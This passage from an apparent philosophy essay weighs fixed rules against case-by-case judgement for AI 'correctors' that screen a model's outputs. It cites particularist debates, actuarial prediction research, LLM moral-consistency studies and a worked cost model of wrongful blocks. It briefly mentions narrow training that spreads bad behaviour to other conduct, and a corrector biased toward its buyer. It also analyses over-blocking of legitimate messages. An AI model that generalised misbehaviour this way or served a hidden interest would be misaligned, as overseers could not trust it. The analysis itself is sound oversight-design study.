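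These experiments began with bad behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about a well-meant rule that is too rigid. They also give a reason to keep a corrector separate. If a corrector adds a line about professional help to every message on an emotional topic, some messages will get worse, but the producer's weights won't change and the rule can't spread to its other conduct. This protection lasts only as long as nobody trains the producer on the corrected messages. The corrector may also be a trained model, and narrow training could then affect its judgement more broadly too.

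### What a second look can add

People often make exceptions for themselves. An assistant who hopes for a promotion may persuade herself that the manager has a right to know about Maria. Kant thought that moral reasoning has to counter this tendency, and asked people to consider whether everyone could act on the same principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a test that people apply in their own reasoning, but someone else can apply it too. A colleague with nothing to gain might ask the assistant whether she would want every assistant to tell managers about illnesses that staff mentioned in confidence.

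A corrector can have the same advantage if it has no stake in the outcome, but being separate doesn't make it impartial. The manager's company may have bought the corrector to protect itself, and the builder may have trained it on managers' verdicts.

It can also be easier to spot a fault than to avoid one. Checking a completed crossword is easier than solving it, and Ji and colleagues relied on a similar difference when they used a small model to correct larger ones. Snoswell and colleagues apply the idea to ethics, arguing that language models understand moral concepts better than they act on them, and that good verifiers could therefore help train better producers.

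The advantage is greatest for faults that appear in the draft. A tired assistant may type the name of Maria's hospital without thinking, and a corrector can find it at once. Omissions are harder to catch. A corrector has to know that engineers skipped a safety test to see that their report should have mentioned it.

The benefit of a second look therefore depends on whether the corrector has its own source of information. Suppose the right reply depends on one easily missed fact in each of 100 calls, and the assistant misses it in 10 of them. A corrector that listens to the calls itself misses such facts 20% of the time. If its mistakes are independent of the assistant's, both miss the fact in only

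100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 calls.

If the corrector tends to miss the same things as the assistant, and overlooks half of the facts she missed, the number rises to 5. If the corrector reads only her notes, and she writes down only what she noticed, the number is 10, the same as with no corrector.

These figures cover only missed facts, and a corrector could weigh the facts it has more fairly than the assistant does. But to reduce the number missed from 10 to 2, it has to listen to every call and work out for itself what matters, which is much of the assistant's job.

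## When a fixed check is worth having despite its errors

A corrector that listens to every call costs almost as much as a second assistant, so an office might prefer a simple rule that blocks any message about someone's illness unless that person has approved the recipient. This rule would block the reply to the doctor, so it doesn't correctly describe when such messages are wrong, but it could still be the best guide the office can get.

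Particularism about what makes acts right does not settle how people should decide what to do, because a standard of rightness and a guide to decisions serve different purposes. Someone could accept all of Dancy's views about reasons and still recommend fixed rules, which many utilitarians also recommend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that combining particularism with such rules is consistent, though its authors know of nobody who has done so. Particularists have tended to distrust rules both as standards and as guides, and David McNaughton calls moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance".

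He would be wrong if rules led people to act rightly more often than unaided judgement does, or if they secured something else of value, such as trust.

### Trusting a stranger's promise

Hooker (2000), in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad*, imagines two farmers, Patty and Gerry, who each offer to help with your harvest next month if you help with theirs now. Without that help you will go bankrupt. Neither the courts nor fear for their reputation would make them keep the promise, and all you know about them is their moral views.

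Hooker thinks that if you need someone to promise you help next month, you should choose Gerry over Patty. Gerry agrees with Ross that breaking a promise always counts against an act, unless the promise was immoral or someone obtained it by force or deceit. He would break his word to save a relative's life, but not to spend the week working for a charity. Patty is a particularist who lives by her beliefs, so next month she might decide that her promise gives her no reason to help, and any fact at all could lead her to that conclusion.

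This argument does not assume that Patty would act wrongly. Hooker points out that someone who never broke a promise would be even more trustworthy than Gerry, although most of us think such a person would sometimes be wrong to keep a promise. He does assume that one purpose of morality is to help people cooperate, and he accepts that some particularists will reject this.

Dancy replies that people can judge case by case and still be predictable. This is certainly true of people we know well. Hooker would trust his particularist friends to keep a promise, though he suspects that such people may really be following principles like Ross's. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a harder problem for generalists. They often defend principles by adding hedges and leaving room for judgement, so they would have to show that people who use hedged principles and judgement are more predictable than people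 who use judgement alone.

The argument from trust therefore works best for simple rules. If Maria knows that the office never discusses her health with anyone she hasn't named, she can decide what to tell the assistant. If the rule makes an exception whenever disclosure would be consistent with the purpose of confidentiality, she knows much less about what will be disclosed.

### How steady language models' judgements are

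An office could use a language model's judgement instead of a rule, and researchers can test how predictable that judgement would be. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested three small models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on four scenarios. In one, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the shop. The others involve a library budget, a choice between two hospital programmes, and the dismissal of a remorseful employee.

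For each scenario, the researchers wrote three questions emphasizing duties, three emphasizing consequences and three emphasizing character, for a total of 36 prompts and 108 answers. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, a notation for what is necessary, possible, required or permitted. The researchers then looked for contradictions between each model's answers about the same scenario from the same ethical standpoint.

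Questions about duty in the dementia scenario had the highest contradiction rate, at 78% (7 of 9 pairs of answers). Many other combinations had no contradictions. Across the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs (about 18%) were contradictory.

Even that figure may overstate the models' inconsistency, because the questions often led them toward opposite answers. One question described the lie as violating a universal duty to tell the truth. Another described telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Llama-3.1-8B answered the first by saying that whether the lie was right depended on motives and consequences, and the second by calling for weighing honesty against harm. A sensible person could give both answers, though Nokhiz and colleagues present them as an example of inconsistency.

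Larger models were more consistent in a milder test. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In at least nine of ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording, every model gave both versions the same yes-or-no verdict. Some models were more sensitive to changes in details such as a person's race or age, which affected DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts in three of ten cases, but in only one when it reasoned before answering.

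The five models all agreed on 79 scenarios. Madur describes their agreement on the other 21 as close to chance, but this is largely because Madur selected those scenarios for disagreement. The average agreement on them implies that one model disagreed with the other four in about 15 of the 21. Over all 100 scenarios, two models would typically differ on about 10. So if a builder replaces the model inside a corrector, the verdicts on some of the office's harder cases will change, even though the office's policy hasn't.

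A fixed rule avoids this problem as long as the corrector can reliably detect the facts the rule depends on. But the rule about approved recipients would also consistently give the doctor the wrong answer, and those answers would pass Madur's test, which does not label any verdict as correct.

### Rules adopted before the temptation

People also use rules to guard against special pleading, which means interpreting their duties in their own favour without realizing it. McKeever and Ridge argue that principles help because people can adopt them before their interests are at stake. An assistant who commits in January to keeping medical confidences can rely on that commitment in March, when the manager who decides on her promotion asks about Maria. If she made the commitment publicly, a convenient exception will also look like a lack of integrity. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites George Ainslie's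 evidence that public resolutions help people stop smoking, because they counter the thought that one cigarette makes no difference.

Dancy thinks the cure for poor judgement is better judgement. Someone tempted to make an exception for herself should look again, as hard as she can, at whether her case really differs from other people's. He admits this can fail, but so can appeals to principle. Generalists find his advice unrealistic. An assistant who has persuaded herself that the manager has a right to know will probably reach the same conclusion when she looks again.

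Dancy distinguishes special pleading from backsliding, in which people know something is wrong and do it anyway. He argues that backsliding gives us no reason to base moral decisions on principles, since it happens after the decision. But a separate check also acts after the decision, so it can stop a message that the assistant knows she shouldn't send. This is a reason to have one, whether it uses a rule or judgement.

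Stephen Darwall argues that people need publicly stated principles to hold each other accountable, and he thinks moral obligation depends on this accountability. Particularists can reply that people hold each other accountable by discussing the reasons in a particular case. This seems right when both parties are people. Maria can ask the assistant, "Why did you tell the manager?" and argue with the answer. This is harder with a language model, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its verdict. With a written rule, Maria can check whether the corrector followed it, and she can object to the rule before anyone applies it to her.

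### The charge of inflexibility

McNaughton calls inflexibility a "serious vice" and blames it partly on people's reliance on principles. Dancy describes people who refuse to make a decision that the facts obviously call for because they can't reconcile it with one they made earlier. He allows that past cases can show what might matter in a new one, but thinks it is a mistake to infer that what mattered before must matter again.

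Generalists can't answer particularists just by letting judgement supplement the rules, because particularists claim that rules distort judgement. Someone who thinks of a doctor's call as "another confidentiality case" may never ask why the doctor is calling. Dancy also warns that refusing to budge is a virtue only in someone who is right, and calls error that can't be corrected "the worst of all worlds".

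An automatic check may also weaken the judgement of the people who use it. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) warns that algorithmic tools can erode expertise and take over decisions that should be left to people's discretion. If the corrector blocks every risky message, the assistant may stop thinking about who is calling, and the office would then lose the judgement it needs when the rule fails.

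### Formulas against experts

Particularists expect people who rely on rules to make worse decisions, and researchers in other fields have been testing this for a century. Recht describes an early test by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in the 1920s tried to predict which prisoners in Illinois would violate parole. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as past employment, and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

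Burgess also compared his method with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists. When his formula predicted that a man would keep to his parole, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%. The formula gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

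The psychologist Paul Meehl collected more such comparisons in a 1954 book, and later researchers combined the results of many studies. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues examined 136 predictions. Formulas and other mechanical methods beat experts by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and experts were substantially better in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 analysis of 48 predictions, led by Stefanía Ægisdóttir, statistical methods did better in 52% and experts in 10%.

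Recht argues that the conditions of the contest almost guarantee this result. There are only a few possible outcomes, the expert and the formula receive the same data, and the researchers score them on their average performance. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, and 70 of them will keep to their parole. Predicting success for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who has only the records and predicts failure for 30 of them can expect to be right only 58 times.

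Experts can do better if they know something that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the 90%. Meehl accepted that experts notice such things, but insisted on judging them by their average success too. The studies suggest that noticing exceptions seldom gives experts an overall advantage.

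Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) describe people as good at collecting information but less good at combining it into a decision. A builder could therefore have the assistant find out who is calling and why, then use a formula to make the decision. The formula would still depend on the assistant noticing what matters.

### Whether the finding carries over to ethics

In *Rules and Principles in Moral Decision Making*, Zamzow (2015) uses this research to argue against particularism. She adds that people can learn to follow rules with judgment rather than blindly. If particularists advise against using rules in practical decisions generally, the evidence suggests that their advice makes decisions worse. If they accept practical rules but reject moral ones, Zamzow thinks they have to explain the difference.

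Particularists can point out that Burgess could check whether a prisoner had violated parole, but no later event shows whether the assistant was right to withhold a message. A builder could score the corrector against reviewers' verdicts, but a high score would show only that it can predict those verdicts. Recht argues that how people score predictions largely determines which method wins. If reviewers disagree about ethics, choosing whose verdicts to count settles much of the argument in advance.

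Many moral decisions also fail to meet the other conditions. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions, and deciding what to write to a grieving customer is one of these. An average score doesn't show how the errors fall on individuals, so Maria can reasonably complain about a disclosure even if the corrector is usually right. The formulas in Recht's argument are based on the outcomes of past cases, whereas a committee may write an ethical rule without any such record.

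So the research does not show that rules beat judgement in ethics, but the lack of an agreed outcome doesn't strengthen the case for experts, because it makes their moral skill hard to measure too. Some parts of moral decisions are ordinary predictions, such as whether a manager who learns about an illness is likely to dismiss the employee, and a formula may well be better than judgement at those. Zamzow's challenge to particularists is strongest there, since they have no special reason to prefer intuition for estimating how often something happens.

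### What a fixed rule costs

Even if judgement makes fewer mistakes, a rule may be worth having if it makes less serious ones. Here is a comparison with invented figures. A fixed rule wrongly blocks 8% of acceptable outputs and lets through 1% of those that would do grave harm. A corrector that uses judgement wrongly blocks 2% and lets through 3%. Let *g* be the share of outputs that would do grave harm, and let *R* be how many times worse a grave harm is than a wrongful block. The average costs per output are

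rule: 0.08(1 − *g*) + 0.01*gR*

judgement: 0.02(1 − *g*) + 0.03*gR*

The rule costs less when

*R* > 3(1 − *g*) / *g*.

| Outputs that would do grave harm | The rule wins if a grave harm is worse than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 wrongful blocks |
| 1 in 100 | 297 wrongful blocks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,997 wrongful blocks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,997 wrongful blocks |

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 outputs would do grave harm. The rule lets through 10 of these and judgement lets through 30, so the rule prevents 20 more harms. But the rule blocks 7,920 acceptable outputs, compared with 1,980 for judgement. That is 5,940 extra blocks, or 297 for each extra harm prevented.

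Choosing *R* is a moral judgement, but an office can make it once, in public, before anyone calls. Someone who thinks no number of wrongful blocks could matter as much as one grave harm should reject both correctors and block everything.

Wrongful blocks can also do grave harm, as when the rule stops the message to the doctor. If more than 1 in 297 of the extra blocks did so, the rule would cause more grave harm than it prevented, and no value of *R* could justify it. The stakes therefore justify a fixed check only if silence is almost always much less harmful than a mistaken message.

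The table also shows why a fixed check works better in a narrow domain. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of all the office's messages, but 1 in 20 of those about people's health, would do grave harm. If the error rates stay the same, applying the rule only to health messages lowers the threshold from 2,997 to 57.

The rule's error rates also have to stay roughly constant. If the office becomes a hospice, where families need frequent medical news, the rule might wrongly block 30% of acceptable messages instead of 8%. If 1 in 100 messages is still dangerous and the other rates don't change, the threshold rises from 297 to 1,386. Judgement might get worse in the hospice too, but a rule about approved recipients can't adapt until someone rewrites it.

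A route of appeal to human judgement makes the rule's mistakes less costly. Suppose people appeal every block. A reviewer releases three-quarters of the acceptable outputs, after a delay that costs a tenth as much as a permanent block, and mistakenly releases 1% of the harmful ones. The average cost of a wrongful block falls from 1 to

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.325.

If both correctors have this appeal process and 1 in 100 outputs would do grave harm, the rule is the better choice once a grave harm is about 98 times as bad as a permanent wrongful block, instead of 297. Appeals help the rule more than the other corrector because the rule makes more wrongful blocks.

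But the reviewer's mistakes roughly double the number of grave harms that get past the rule, from 10 to about 20 in 100,000 outputs. If a grave harm is more than 540 times as bad as a wrongful block, the rule works better without appeals. A few absolute prohibitions, like those in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, could make sense for harms that severe. For messages about Maria, the office would want a reviewer the doctor could reach within minutes.
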